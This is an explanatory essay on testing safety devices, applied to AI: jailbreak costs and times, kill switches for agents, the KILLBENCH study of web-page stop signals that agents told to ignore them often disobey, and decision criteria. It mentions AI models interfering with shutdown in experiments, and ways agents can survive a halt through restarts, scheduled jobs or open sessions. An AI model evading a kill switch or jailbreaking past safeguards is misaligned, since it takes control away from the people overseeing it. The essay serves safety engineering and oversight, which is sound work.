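The UK AI Security Institute is an outside tester that attacks the safeguards of several companies. In December 2025 it reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. It also compared two models released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public jailbreak, which worked on 98% of harmful biology requests. On the second, it took more than seven hours to develop a new jailbreak, which worked on 89%.

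This fortyfold increase shows that a developer can make an expert's work much harder. It doesn't show that safeguards in general became forty times better in six months, because it compares only two models, and much of the difference is between copying a known attack and inventing one. The Institute found large differences even among recent systems. On one model, a universal jailbreak took five hours for biology and ten minutes for another kind of harmful request. A developer that publishes only its biology result may be leaving out weaker ones.

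More capable models weren't reliably harder to defeat. In a public attack competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, took about 20 minutes to defeat. A separate output filter gives little protection with these models, because users can run them without it.

The Institute's times are for experts, and it expects a novice to need far longer. It also warns that an answer may break the rules without being accurate or usable, so a successful jailbreak doesn't necessarily help someone build a weapon.

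In 2026, the Institute's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The subject and the system both differed from those in the earlier seven-hour result, so the shorter time does not show that safeguards had weakened.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measured how much it costs to find a universal jailbreak. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes 1,500 attacks, all built from publicly documented methods, on each of four models. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which FAR.AI takes to mean that one would cost more than $14,200.

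FAR.AI tested all four models the same way, so its figures are better for comparing companies than the companies' own. They also show that an attacker refused by one service may be able to buy the same help cheaply from another. But FAR.AI describes its test as a minimum standard, and the test didn't include new attacks that an expert might invent. The attacker in the example claim can spend almost $30,000, about twice what it cost to search the two strongest models.

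## Testing a kill switch

People attack a busy filter every day, so its developer learns something about it from ordinary use. A kill switch, like the petrol tank's trip, may not be needed for years. Factories and stock markets have used emergency stops for much longer than AI developers have, and both have rules about what a stop must do.

### Emergency stops on machines

A single action, such as pressing a button or pulling a cable, must be enough to trigger a machine's emergency stop, according to the trade magazine Control Design. The 1996 edition of ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires the stop to override every other function in every operating mode, and to block every start command until someone resets it (ISO, 1996). Under the later edition, resetting must be deliberate and must not itself start the machine (ISO, 2015).

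Another international standard, IEC 60204-1, defines three ways to stop a machine. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine brakes, then cuts it. A category 2 stop brakes the machine the same way but leaves the power on afterwards. Emergency stops use category 0 or 1.

Cutting the power at once can be the wrong choice. Without power, a heavy spinning part keeps turning until friction stops it, as Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* points out. A powered motor could have braked it. Leuze, which makes industrial sensors, warns that a vertical arm without a brake can drop when its compressed air is shut off. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* says conveyor belts, robotic arms and computer-controlled cutting machines often need a category 1 stop. The American standard allowed only category 0 for emergency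 stops until a revision in 2002. As with Chernobyl's shutdown button, testers have to check what the machine does while it is stopping, as well as whether it stops.

An AI agent may also be partway through a task when it is stopped. If it is moving customer records between two databases, ending its program at once may leave some records in neither. The equivalent of a category 1 stop would let the current transfer finish and then cut the agent off. But an agent that has started doing harm might use the extra seconds to do more, so ordinary software outside the model should finish or undo the transfer. If no such software exists, the company should decide before an emergency whether to risk a damaged database or give a dangerous agent a few more seconds.

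Two smaller rules in the 1996 standard also suit AI. The first is that the stop must not disable equipment for releasing trapped people. Similarly, a kill switch shouldn't shut down the logs and tools that staff need to find out what the agent did. The second is to avoid confusion between active and inactive stop devices, for example when someone has disconnected a portable control panel. The unconnected red button at Buncefield caused the same confusion.

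An emergency stop supplements a machine's main protection. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* calls it a complementary measure because it doesn't keep people away from the hazard.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, bought and sold shares for 45 minutes before anyone stopped it. The firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC, which regulates the US stock market, describes what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

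The program was a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Knight had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the last one. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders switched it on. The old code no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders. It turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second.

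Knight had several chances to notice the error. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned it, but nobody had designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening, but the monitoring tool gave no automatic warnings, didn't display the applicable limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it didn't stop the router.

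Staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and the old code on those servers then did the same damage. Knight had no procedure for halting the router, and the SEC found that the firm's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The firm already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in another trading group, so it knew how to build them. Its reviews had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but hadn't covered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A drill simulating a router fault could have revealed that nobody knew when to disconnect it.

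### The European rules for trading software

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders, on any or all of the markets they use. A firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client each order came from, which lets it single out a faulty program instead of stopping everything.

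Cancelling orders would not have been enough at Knight, because the router would have kept sending new ones and millions of trades had already gone through. The regulation therefore also requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm without disrupting the market and for managing any remaining orders and positions. The trading system must also switch off automatically after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

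Firms have to validate their systems and controls every year, including by running the systems at twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months, without affecting live trading. Testing at high volume is sensible for a kill function because a fault like Knight's produces far more orders than usual just when staff need to cancel them. Firms must also periodically test whether people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours.

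Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. Knight's router would have made about 7,400 trades in that time, so even a prompt alert can only limit the damage. The article on the kill function doesn't set a tolerated failure rate, and firms carry out the yearly validation themselves. Compliance with these rules is therefore a useful minimum but doesn't establish a PFD.

### Where an AI system can be stopped

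An AI agent is usually a program that sends requests to a model, which often runs on other machines, and carries out the actions the model chooses. It may use passwords and services that belong to several organisations. Stopping it can therefore mean several different things.

*AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, describes possible ways to stop an AI system at each level, from chips and data centres up to software. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published the analysis in November 2026, while US politicians were proposing kill-switch laws. It uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control at a level, who may not be the system's developer.

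Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents in August 2026. It followed a government-backed assessment in July that, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, found 19 cases of agents taking autonomous actions that involved real people or organisations. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. The NCSC warns that ending the agent's process may not be enough, and that staff may also have to cut its network access and its connection to the model.

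The table combines the two approaches. The owners it lists are typical, and a company has to identify those for its own system.

| Level | Example of a stop | Who usually controls it | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | End the agent's program | The company running the agent | Tasks it has delegated or scheduled, or a copy that other software restarts |
| Credentials | Cancel its passwords, keys and login sessions | The company, and outside services that accept them | Work that needs no login |
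| Model connection | Refuse its requests to the model | The developer or cloud company that serves the model | Commands the agent has already received |
| Network | Block one address, or cut many connections | Network staff, or a cloud or internet provider | Programs that run locally |
| Chips | Disconnect the chips running the model | The data centre's operator | Copies on other chips |
| Data centre | Cut the building's power | The operator | Copies in other buildings |

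A stop at the bottom of the table is harder for an agent to survive, but it affects more people. Disconnecting one chip may interrupt a few users, whereas cutting a data centre's power could also take a hospital's records offline. Feldgoise and colleagues advise choosing the least disruptive stop, or combination of stops, that will end the incident. Staff can do that only if they know where the incident is coming from. Giving every agent its own identity, as the NCSC recommends, helps them trace it. European trading rules similarly require firms to trace every order.

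A rehearsal also makes it easy to discover problems with the order in which staff act. For example, staff who cut a whole site's network first may lose the connection they need to cancel the agent's passwords or see what is still running.

Someone must also have the authority to use the kill switch. According to Financial Express, *The Law of Stop*, a September 2026 paper by Oren Perez, analysed 1,213 AI incidents and concluded that about 80% had no usable stop. In four out of five of those, the missing element was legal rather than technical. The figures depend on how Perez classified the incidents, but they suggest that a company should check its contracts as well as its software. If an agent runs on a cloud provider's machines, the company should know in advance whether the provider will disconnect it outside working hours, and on whose instructions.

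### What a developer cannot stop

A company can fairly easily stop what runs on servers it controls. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, who calls a local cut-off switch "probably technically trivial" because someone can unplug a cable, but considers a worldwide shutdown almost impossible.

A developer's kill switch can't stop copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. Once people have downloaded the files, the developer can stop offering them but can't take them back. The same is true of stolen copies. If a model is acceptably safe only when every copy can be stopped, the developer can't rely on a kill switch after publishing the files, so it has to take this into account when deciding whether to publish them.

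A kill switch also can't undo actions the agent may already have taken, such as publishing private data or sending a payment. A claim that a kill switch works should therefore state which machines and accounts the switch covers and how early it has to stop the agent.

Hall also describes a proposal by Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, for chips that stop unless they receive an authorised message every minute. Like the tank circuit that closes the valve when a wire breaks, they would stop when the signal is lost. This could stop copies running on any chip that has the feature, whoever owns the chip. But a fault in the signal would also halt harmless work on all these chips, and older chips without the feature would keep running.

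### The drill

Testers can now write the claim. Suppose a company's agent writes and installs software, and a red team has found that the agent could copy the customer database to the internet in as little as 12 minutes.

> If the agent starts working outside its task, the switch stops it and everything it has started within 12 minutes of the first unauthorised action. The switch covers the company's own machines and a written list of outside accounts. It fails on no more than 1 in 20 demands. It doesn't stop unrelated services, and the agent can't start again until a named person allows it.

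Testing the stop command alone would check only part of this claim. Checking the rest requires a drill that includes the people involved. The company should run the drill first on a test copy, then on the live system with a harmless task.

1. **Prepare something to stop.** Have the agent delegate part of its task to other agents, schedule a job for an hour later, and log in to an outside account that the testers own. One supervisor knows about the drill and can call it off, but the staff who will respond do not.
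2. **Trigger it unannounced.** Make the agent do something harmless that the monitoring program should flag. Start the clock at that action, because waiting for the alert would leave out the time it takes to detect the problem.
3. **Time each step.** Record when the alert appears, when someone reads it, when someone orders the halt, and when the agent takes its last action.
4. **Look for survivors.** Check network traffic and account records from a machine that the switch doesn't control. Try the cancelled passwords and any login session that was already open. Wait until after the scheduled job was due, to see whether it runs.
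5. **Check the side effects.** Find out whether any data is incomplete, whether other services stopped, and whether the logs survived.
6. **Restart safely.** Clear the queued actions, repair half-finished work and confirm which version of the software is on every machine. Then have the named person approve the restart, and begin with limited access.

The fourth step often takes the longest. Many systems automatically restart a program that stops unexpectedly, so a process can disappear from the control screen and come back a minute later. If the scheduled job runs an hour after the shutdown, the switch has failed.

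Knight's experience is a reason to take the sixth step seriously. Its staff assumed it was safe to go back to the earlier code, but that code was the problem.

A drill can still make the switch look better than it is. Vermeer told Hall that companies' incentives are "just not aligned" with using a kill switch, because a shutdown disrupts operations and puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. Someone who suspects a drill may order the halt quickly because they expect it to do little harm, but in a real incident they might spend ten minutes looking for a reason not to.

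### A time budget

Suppose that in the first drill, detecting the problem takes five minutes, getting a manager's approval takes eight, and the halt takes one more to reach every machine. The company then lets the engineer on duty order a halt without approval, which cuts the eight minutes to one.

| Step | With a manager's approval | With authority given in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
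| Decide and order the halt | 8 minutes | 1 minute |
| Reach every machine | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Total | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Compared with the 12-minute limit | 2 minutes late | 5 minutes to spare |

With the manager in the chain, a faster switch would not have helped, because the total would be 13 minutes even if the halt reached every machine instantly. The company would have had to cut detection from five minutes to less than three, which might mean a more sensitive monitor and more false alerts.

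The seven minutes come from one drill, and an average over several drills can hide failures. If detection takes five minutes by day but 11 at night, the total at night is 13 minutes, which is too late to save the database. Testers should compare each drill with the limit separately and hold some drills at night and at weekends. The NCSC suggests that organisations may want to start by running experiments during office hours, when more people can oversee them, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

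The limit of 1 failure in 20 is the same as for the output filter, so the company would again need 59 successes in a row. At one drill a month, that would take nearly five years, and the agent and the staff would have changed long before then. But the automatic parts can be tested without a drill. Testers can halt a test copy of the agent hundreds of times overnight and use the monthly drills to measure how people respond. If a program, not a person, orders the halt, testers can run the whole chain overnight too.

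Staff who are given authority in advance to stop the agent will stop some harmless work. If the monitor gives two false alerts a week and each stops the agent for 15 minutes, the company loses 26 hours of the agent's work a year. It can limit the disruption by letting staff make only easily reversed stops, such as pausing the agent and blocking its network access, and leaving wider shutdowns to managers.

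The limit can also change. If a new model could copy the database in six minutes, the seven-minute response would be too slow, even though the switch worked as well as before.

Some harms build up gradually and have no single deadline. Knight's loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading. If the loss had grown evenly, a firm that could bear $20 million would have had two minutes to stop the router. For harms like this, the company has to decide how much damage it could accept and work out the time limit from that.

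### KILLBENCH: asking an agent to stop

A website owner may need to stop an agent that somebody else is running. The owner can't end the agent's process or cancel its connection to the model, but the agent does read the website's pages. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested whether text on a page can make a harmful agent stop. They call this an external kill switch, and their benchmark for it is KILLBENCH.

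The benchmark has 550 harmful prompts that use ten kinds of jailbreak. They cover eight subjects, including harassment, cybercrime, misinformation and the collection of personal information, and send agents to seven websites in an isolated test environment. The benchmark also has 250 harmless tasks to test how the signals affect legitimate agents.

Lee and colleagues used four agent configurations. The default agent reads pages as text, and a multimodal one also uses images. A third is instructed to ignore any stop signal it finds on a page. The fourth runs on an open model with its safety training removed. The first three each ran on four models, making 13 combinations of agent and model in total.

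A signal can fail because the agent never reads it or because the agent reads it and carries on. Lee and colleagues call these failures of delivery and compliance, and measured only compliance. They put the signal on the second page of every task and made sure it reached any agent that hadn't already refused. Their results are therefore upper limits on what a real website could expect. If 83% of the agents that read a signal obey it, but only 60% read it, about half will stop.

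The test used four signals: a direct order to stop, a legal warning, a string of characters optimised by computer, and AutoGuard, a text chosen by an automated search. A halt counted only if the agent stopped as soon as it met the signal, before doing anything harmful. The rates below exclude tasks that the agent had already refused.

| Model | Average halt rate, all signals and agents | Best signal, default agent | Best signal, agent told to ignore signals |
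|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.2% | 96.6% | 20.2% |
| Grok-4.3 | 42.4% | 89.4% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3.6 | 25.7% | 47.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma4 | 8.9% | 22.4% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 without safety training | 19.0% | 39.5% (its only configuration) | Not tested |

The highest result was 98.1%, for AutoGuard on the multimodal agent running Grok-4.3. But a website owner doesn't know which model is visiting, so picking the best signal for each model overstates how well the method works. Across all 13 combinations, AutoGuard averaged 47.1%, the direct order 46.3%, the legal warning 22.6% and the optimised string 3.7%. The kind of jailbreak and the subject of the task affected the results much less than the model did.

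The last column of the table matters most for safety. The direct order failed to stop the default GPT-5.2 agent about 3% of the time, which might look like a respectable PFD, but it failed 80% of the time when the agent had instructions to ignore such signals. Anyone who wants to misuse an agent can add instructions like these.

Qwen3.6 completed 60.5% of the harmful tasks when there was no signal, but about 89% when the page contained the optimised string. A useless signal shouldn't make an agent complete more harmful tasks, so the two sets of runs may not be comparable, and it is hard to say how many of the halts would have happened anyway. Other evidence suggests that the better signals had an effect. In roughly nine out of ten of the halts credited to AutoGuard, the default agents mentioned it in their reasoning.

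Lee and colleagues ran each combination once, so they give no margins of error. They used a language model to judge whether the agent had refused, and its judgments closely matched those of a person who checked 100 steps. They didn't measure whether agents that carried on caused harm. All the tests involved web browsing, so the results may not apply to agents that write software or control machines.

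### The signals stopped harmless agents too

Lee and colleagues then showed GPT-5.2 the same signals while it worked on the 250 harmless tasks. The halt rates in this table are lower than those above because they cover all the harmful prompts, including those the model refused without help, and are averaged across the three GPT-5.2 agents.

| Signal | Harmful tasks halted | Harmless tasks completed |
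|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| Direct order | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 6.1% | 48.4% |
| AutoGuard | 50.0% | 22.0% |

Every signal stopped harmless agents from completing some of their tasks. Under the direct order, they finished about two tasks in 250. AutoGuard was the best compromise, but it still prevented nearly three-quarters of the work they would otherwise have completed. The optimised string hardly stopped any harmful tasks, yet it lowered the harmless agents' completion rate by 30 percentage points.

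As with the output filter, these false activations matter more when harmful use is rare. If one visiting agent in 1,000 were harmful and the GPT-5.2 rates applied, AutoGuard would spoil more than 1,100 harmless tasks for every harmful one it halted.

Lee and colleagues suggest putting a signal only on pages where an agent could do serious harm, such as payment or account settings. A website could also turn the signal on only during an attack. People accept that a factory's emergency stop also halts healthy machines because they rarely press it, but they would not accept a stop that went off whenever anyone walked in.

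### Obeying a signal and losing access

A stop signal works only if the model follows it, but the signal is needed when the model is already misbehaving. The same instructions that make an agent harmful can also lead it to ignore the signal, which would be a common-cause failure. In a layer of protection analysis, the signal would therefore not count as an independent layer.

Cutting off access doesn't need the model's cooperation. If a bank cancels an agent's login session, the agent can't make payments through it, whatever its instructions. The cancellation can still fail because of a software fault or an account that staff forgot, but engineers can look for such faults in the usual way. A website owner can similarly block a suspicious account or address, though the agent may return under another one. A signal may still be worth adding where nobody can cut off access, as long as nobody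 relies on it.

Some developers may have built a kill switch that works only if the model cooperates, without realising it. For example, the halt button might only send the agent a message telling it to finish. To check for this, testers can replace the model with a simple program that ignores every message and keeps requesting harmless actions. If the switch can't stop this program, it depends on the model's cooperation. The program also can't recognise a test and behave better because of it.

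In controlled experiments, AI models have sometimes interfered with attempts to shut down AI systems, so agents must not be able to reach the switch or anything it depends on, including the monitoring program, the network that carries the halt order and the software that could restart the agent. To check this, a red team can take over a test agent's account, with the same permissions as the real agent, and try to delay a halt. If the team can edit the monitoring program's records, for example, the alert that should prompt staff to act may never appear.

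## Deciding whether to keep, repair, restrict or remove the device

After the tests, the people responsible for a device have six main options.

| Decision | Results that lead to it |
|---|---|
| Rely on it | Even the cautious end of the evidence meets the written claim, including the limit on false activations |
| Keep it but count on nothing from it | It probably does more good than harm, but the tests don't support the claim |
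| Repair it and retest | The tests found a specific fault that someone can correct |
| Limit the hazard until it passes | The other protections aren't enough at the present level of hazard |
| Replace it | The fault lies in the design or keeps coming back after repairs |
| Remove it | It does more harm than good, and no quick repair would change that |

Owners can combine these options. Suppose the trip on the petrol tank takes eight minutes to stop the flow but has only six. The depot could order a faster valve and meanwhile fill the tank at half speed, which gives the trip 12 minutes. If an AI model's filter has failed, the developer could limit the hazard by offering the model only to customers it has vetted. Owners who no longer rely on a device at all give it a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1 in every calculation, as if it weren't there.

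### Setting the criteria before the test

The company should write down which results lead to which decision before anyone sees the results. If the trip fails once in 598 tests, a manager who has already paid for it may argue that something was unusual about the failed test. He may be right, but he wouldn't have looked for anything unusual in the 597 tests the trip passed.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities in its draft safety policy. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber attacks. The final policy, published in August, omitted them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the model's results influenced the change.

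A company that discovers its criteria are wrong can change them, as long as it publishes its reasons and uses the new criteria to judge a new test.

### When the benefit exceeds the cost

A hypothetical device faces 20 demands a year, each of which causes one harm if nothing stops it. The maker claims that the device stops 90% of them, which would avert 18 harms. The device also activates 30 times a year when there is no hazard, and its owner considers five of these interruptions as bad as one harm. The false activations are therefore as bad as 6 harms, so the net benefit would be equivalent to averting 12 harms a year.

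The owner has tested the device only four times in realistic conditions, and it worked three times. With so few tests, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is about 25%. At that rate, it would avert 5 harms but have drawbacks equivalent to 6, so the owner would be better off without it.

| Share of demands stopped | Harms averted | Cost of false activations | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (the maker's claim) | 18 | 6 | 12 |
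| 75% (three tests out of four) | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| 30% (break-even) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 25% (lower bound) | 5 | 6 | −1 |

Nobody should rely on this device yet, but the owner could reasonably use the best estimate of 75% to decide whether to leave it switched on. The lower bound is the better guide if a false activation could kill someone or if the owner couldn't easily remove the device later.

Ten new tests would probably show whether the device does better than the break-even rate of 30%. If it works in at least six of them, the lower bound on its success rate is just above 30%. A device that stops 90% of demands would almost always pass six tests, while one that stops 25% would do so only about 2% of the time. If the tests take three months, leaving the device on during that time has a net benefit equal to preventing three harms if the maker is right, and a net loss equal to a quarter of one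 harm if the success rate is at its current lower bound, so it makes sense to leave it on.

The cost of the tests matters too. If each test costs as much as half a harm, all ten cost 5, which a good device makes up for within six months. If each test destroys expensive equipment and costs as much as five harms, the ten cost 50, and a good device takes more than four years to make up for them. No test is worth running if false activations do as much damage as 25 harms a year, because even a device that averted all 20 harms a year would do more harm than good.

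A device can also be worth keeping even if it performs worse than expected. The raised brake light prevented far fewer crashes than its trials had suggested, but the savings still exceeded the cost.

### Four days of a stock market circuit breaker

A stock market circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading after a large price movement, to give frightened investors time to think. China's took effect on 4 January 2016. A rise or fall of more than 5% in an index of 300 large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a move of more than 7% closed the market for the day, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland.

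The market closed early on the circuit breaker's first day. CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016) describes how prices reached the 5% limit just after one o'clock and plunged again once trading resumed. Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) reports that the market closed after 13 minutes on 7 January. The authorities suspended the rule that night.

In Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016), the market regulator says that the breaker did more harm than good but wasn't the main cause of the slump. Analysts thought the two limits were too low and too close together. After a halt at 5%, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would leave them unable to sell until the next day, so they had a reason to sell at once. People disagree about whether many did. We can't settle the question from two bad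 days, because nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the breaker.

Suspending the breaker was reasonable even on such weak evidence. China's market had operated without one until that week, so the suspension returned it to familiar conditions, whereas waiting for better data could have led to more early closures. The choice of limits is harder to defend, because the main Shanghai index had fallen 7.4% in a single day the previous June. Testing the rule on past prices would have shown roughly how often it would close the market, though not how investors would react to it.

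### Air bags that killed children

Early air bags did far more good than harm. In February 1997, the US road safety agency NHTSA estimated that they had saved more than 1,750 people since 1986. It had also identified 62 crashes in which an air bag killed someone, and 38 of the dead were children, according to NHTSA's *Lower Powered Air Bags*. By these figures, removing every air bag would have led to about 28 deaths for each one it prevented.

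But the overall figures hid a group for whom air bags did more harm than good. *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* (Kahane, 2006) reports that by late 1995 statistics already showed a higher risk of death with air bags for children up to age 12. An air bag has to fill very quickly, so it can badly injure anyone too close. Children slid towards it when the driver braked, and a baby in a rear-facing seat was close to it all the time. Short drivers often sat near the steering wheel. NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2005) lists 84 drivers killed by air bags, including 31 women no taller than 5 feet 2 inches.

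NHTSA made different decisions for different people. It urged parents to put children in the back seat, and manufacturers fitted air bag off switches in pickup trucks that had no back seat. For everyone else, the air bags stayed on while engineers made them less forceful. From 2003, manufacturers introduced cars with advanced air bags, which switch off or inflate gently when a child is in front.

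Manufacturers doubted that the gentler air bags would pass an NHTSA test in which a car carrying unbelted dummies hit a barrier at 30 miles an hour. In March 1997, NHTSA let them use a test with a more gradual deceleration instead. NHTSA had good reasons for the change, although relaxing a test after bad results usually deserves suspicion. Many more people were wearing seat belts by then, so protecting unbelted adults mattered less than it had when the test was written. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (1997) also described the change openly as an interim solution.

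The redesigned bags needed retesting because weaker ones might protect adults less. NHTSA's forecasts for unbelted adults ranged from almost no change to 16% more deaths. Kahane compared cars with the original bags to cars that had passed the new test, using crashes from 1998 to 2003. In low- and moderate-speed crashes, air bags killed 75 children in the first group and 15 in the second, although the second group had spent more time on the road. The rate was 83% lower in the second group, whereas NHTSA had predicted a 44% reduction for children over one year old. The risk for adults in frontal crashes didn't change significantly, even for those without belts. The new cars met both of NHTSA's aims, but the figures don't isolate the effect of weaker bags, because these cars may have been safer in other ways and some still had bags as powerful as before.

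### The Omega sprinklers

On 14 October 1998, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) and the manufacturer Central Sprinkler announced a recall of about 8.4 million Omega fire sprinklers made since 1982. CPSC (1998) alleged that 30 to 40% of the Omegas removed from buildings for testing failed to activate properly. In some buildings, every one tested failed. According to Business Insurance's *Sprinkler maker suing insurers for recall cover* (1998), rubber seals inside the sprinklers had swollen.

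Central maintained that the failure rate was low. CPSC knew of only 17 fires in which Omegas had not worked, but most sprinklers never face a fire. If the test results were typical, about three million Omegas were useless and their owners had no way of noticing. The tested sprinklers may have been worse than average, since owners who suspected a problem had more reason to send theirs in. Still, Fire Engineering's *“Almost” is not good enough for sprinklers* reports that 30% of 800 samples failed tests by UL, the company that had certified the Omega. UL blamed contaminants in the water, which may be why the seals swelled, but a sprinkler has to work with the water in its building.

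A sprinkler that fails a third of the time still puts out some fires, and leaving it in place does little harm. CPSC therefore told owners not to shut their systems down while they checked which sprinklers they had. It also told them to install smoke detectors on every floor and rehearse an escape plan. In effect, owners were to keep the Omegas until new sprinklers arrived, without relying on them.

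A replacement also needs testing, especially if it comes from the same manufacturer. In July 2001, Central recalled another 35 million sprinklers with rubber seals because corrosion or contaminants in the water could stop them from activating (CPSC, 2001).

### From red-team hours to a decision

An AI developer also needs a way to turn test results into one of these decisions. In the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer plots each red team member's time spent against the number of harmful questions answered. It combines these curves to estimate how much the safeguards would slow down a novice, and so how many novices would give up.

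This simplified example of the calculation uses invented figures. Ten people a year try to make a pathogen. Each needs answers to 60 questions and gets one answer a day from an unprotected model. Anyone who gets all 60 answers has a 10% chance of success. Without any AI model, there would be 0.02 successes a year, and the developer has decided to tolerate at most 0.05 additional successes a year.

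| Extra time to get past the safeguards | Length of an attempt | People who last that long | Successes a year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unprotected model) | 60 days | 30% | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Two days per question | 180 days | 4% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Half a day per question | 90 days | 20% | 0.20 | 0.18 |

If the red team needs two extra days per question, the developer can release the model. If someone later finds a method that takes half a day, the added risk is more than three times the limit, and the developer has to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

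To find such a method in time, the red team keeps working after the release and may buy jailbreaks on black markets, as an attacker could. Clymer and colleagues allow the developer a month to respond. The developer can take that long because a new jailbreak speeds up only the work an attacker has left, so someone halfway through still has to do the other half. Clymer and colleagues leave open what to do about harms that take only a few requests.

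Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) object to putting a number on the risk because they think a numerical limit would suggest more rigour than anyone can yet achieve. Their *Safety case template for frontier AI* aims to show only that a model poses no "unacceptable" cyber risk. Their criticism applies to the last column of the table, which depends on guesses about how many people would try to get past the filter and how long they would persist. But a red team can't tell from the word "unacceptable" which result should lead to a repair. A developer can set a threshold for something it can measure, such as the hours needed to get past the filter, and use the risk estimate as a rough guide when choosing it. The AI Security Institute likewise argues that thresholds on measured effectiveness would make decisions about releasing a model transparent.

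### What developers have said would be enough

Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, looked for thresholds like these in the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies, which are policies explaining how each company will manage the most serious risks. They scored each framework on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 10% means the framework barely mentions something, and 50% means it covers it but leaves important gaps.

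| What the framework should contain | Highest score of any company |
|---|---|
| A description in words of how good safeguards against misuse must be | 75% |
| A measurable threshold for those safeguards | 10% |
| Proof that the safeguards meet the threshold | 25% |
| A commitment to stop if safeguards aren't good enough | 50% |

Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company had committed to anything as specific as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Even with a filter's test results, a reader could therefore seldom predict from these documents whether the developer would release, restrict or withdraw the model.

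The commitments to stop also leave room for discretion. xAI wrote that it "may" shut a system down if the risks are "material and unjustifiable." Anthropic's framework allowed it to consider lowering its required safeguards if a competitor had released an equally dangerous model without them. Holding back one model does achieve less when a similar one is already available, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all.

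Companies can fairly argue that a threshold fixed today may be wrong next year. But unless a company explains the change, outsiders can't tell whether it is a sensible correction or a retreat from its commitment. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had become weaker without a clear explanation.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. They also involve judgement, and SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework used in the study. Even so, the low scores don't come only from an impossible standard, because a company that copied the best published commitment on each point would score 54%, three times the median.

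### Is an unproven device better than none?

During the dispute over the Omega sprinkler, some supporters of sprinklers argued that "almost" was good enough, a view that Fire Engineering called bizarre. Their argument has some force, because people were going to live and work in those buildings anyway, and a sprinkler that works two times out of three is better than none.

Opponents of unproven devices worry first about false assurance, which arises when people trust a device and take less care. The harm this does depends on how good the device is. If we ignore false activations, a device that stops 25% of 20 demands leaves 15 harms. If people relax and demands rise by about a third, to 27, about 20 harms get through, as many as there were without the device. A device that stops 90% would still do some good until demands had risen tenfold. False assurance is most dangerous with a weak device,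 and an owner who hasn't tested a device can't rule out that it is weak. The supervisors who gave the tank operator other jobs increased the demands on their new shutoff by far more than a third.

The other worry is that an unproven device will crowd out something better, which happens only if the two compete. A household could afford both an Omega sprinkler and a smoke detector, so keeping the sprinkler didn't stop it from having the detector. But if a factory can pay for only one measure, choosing a device that averts five harms a year over one that would avert ten results in five more harms a year.

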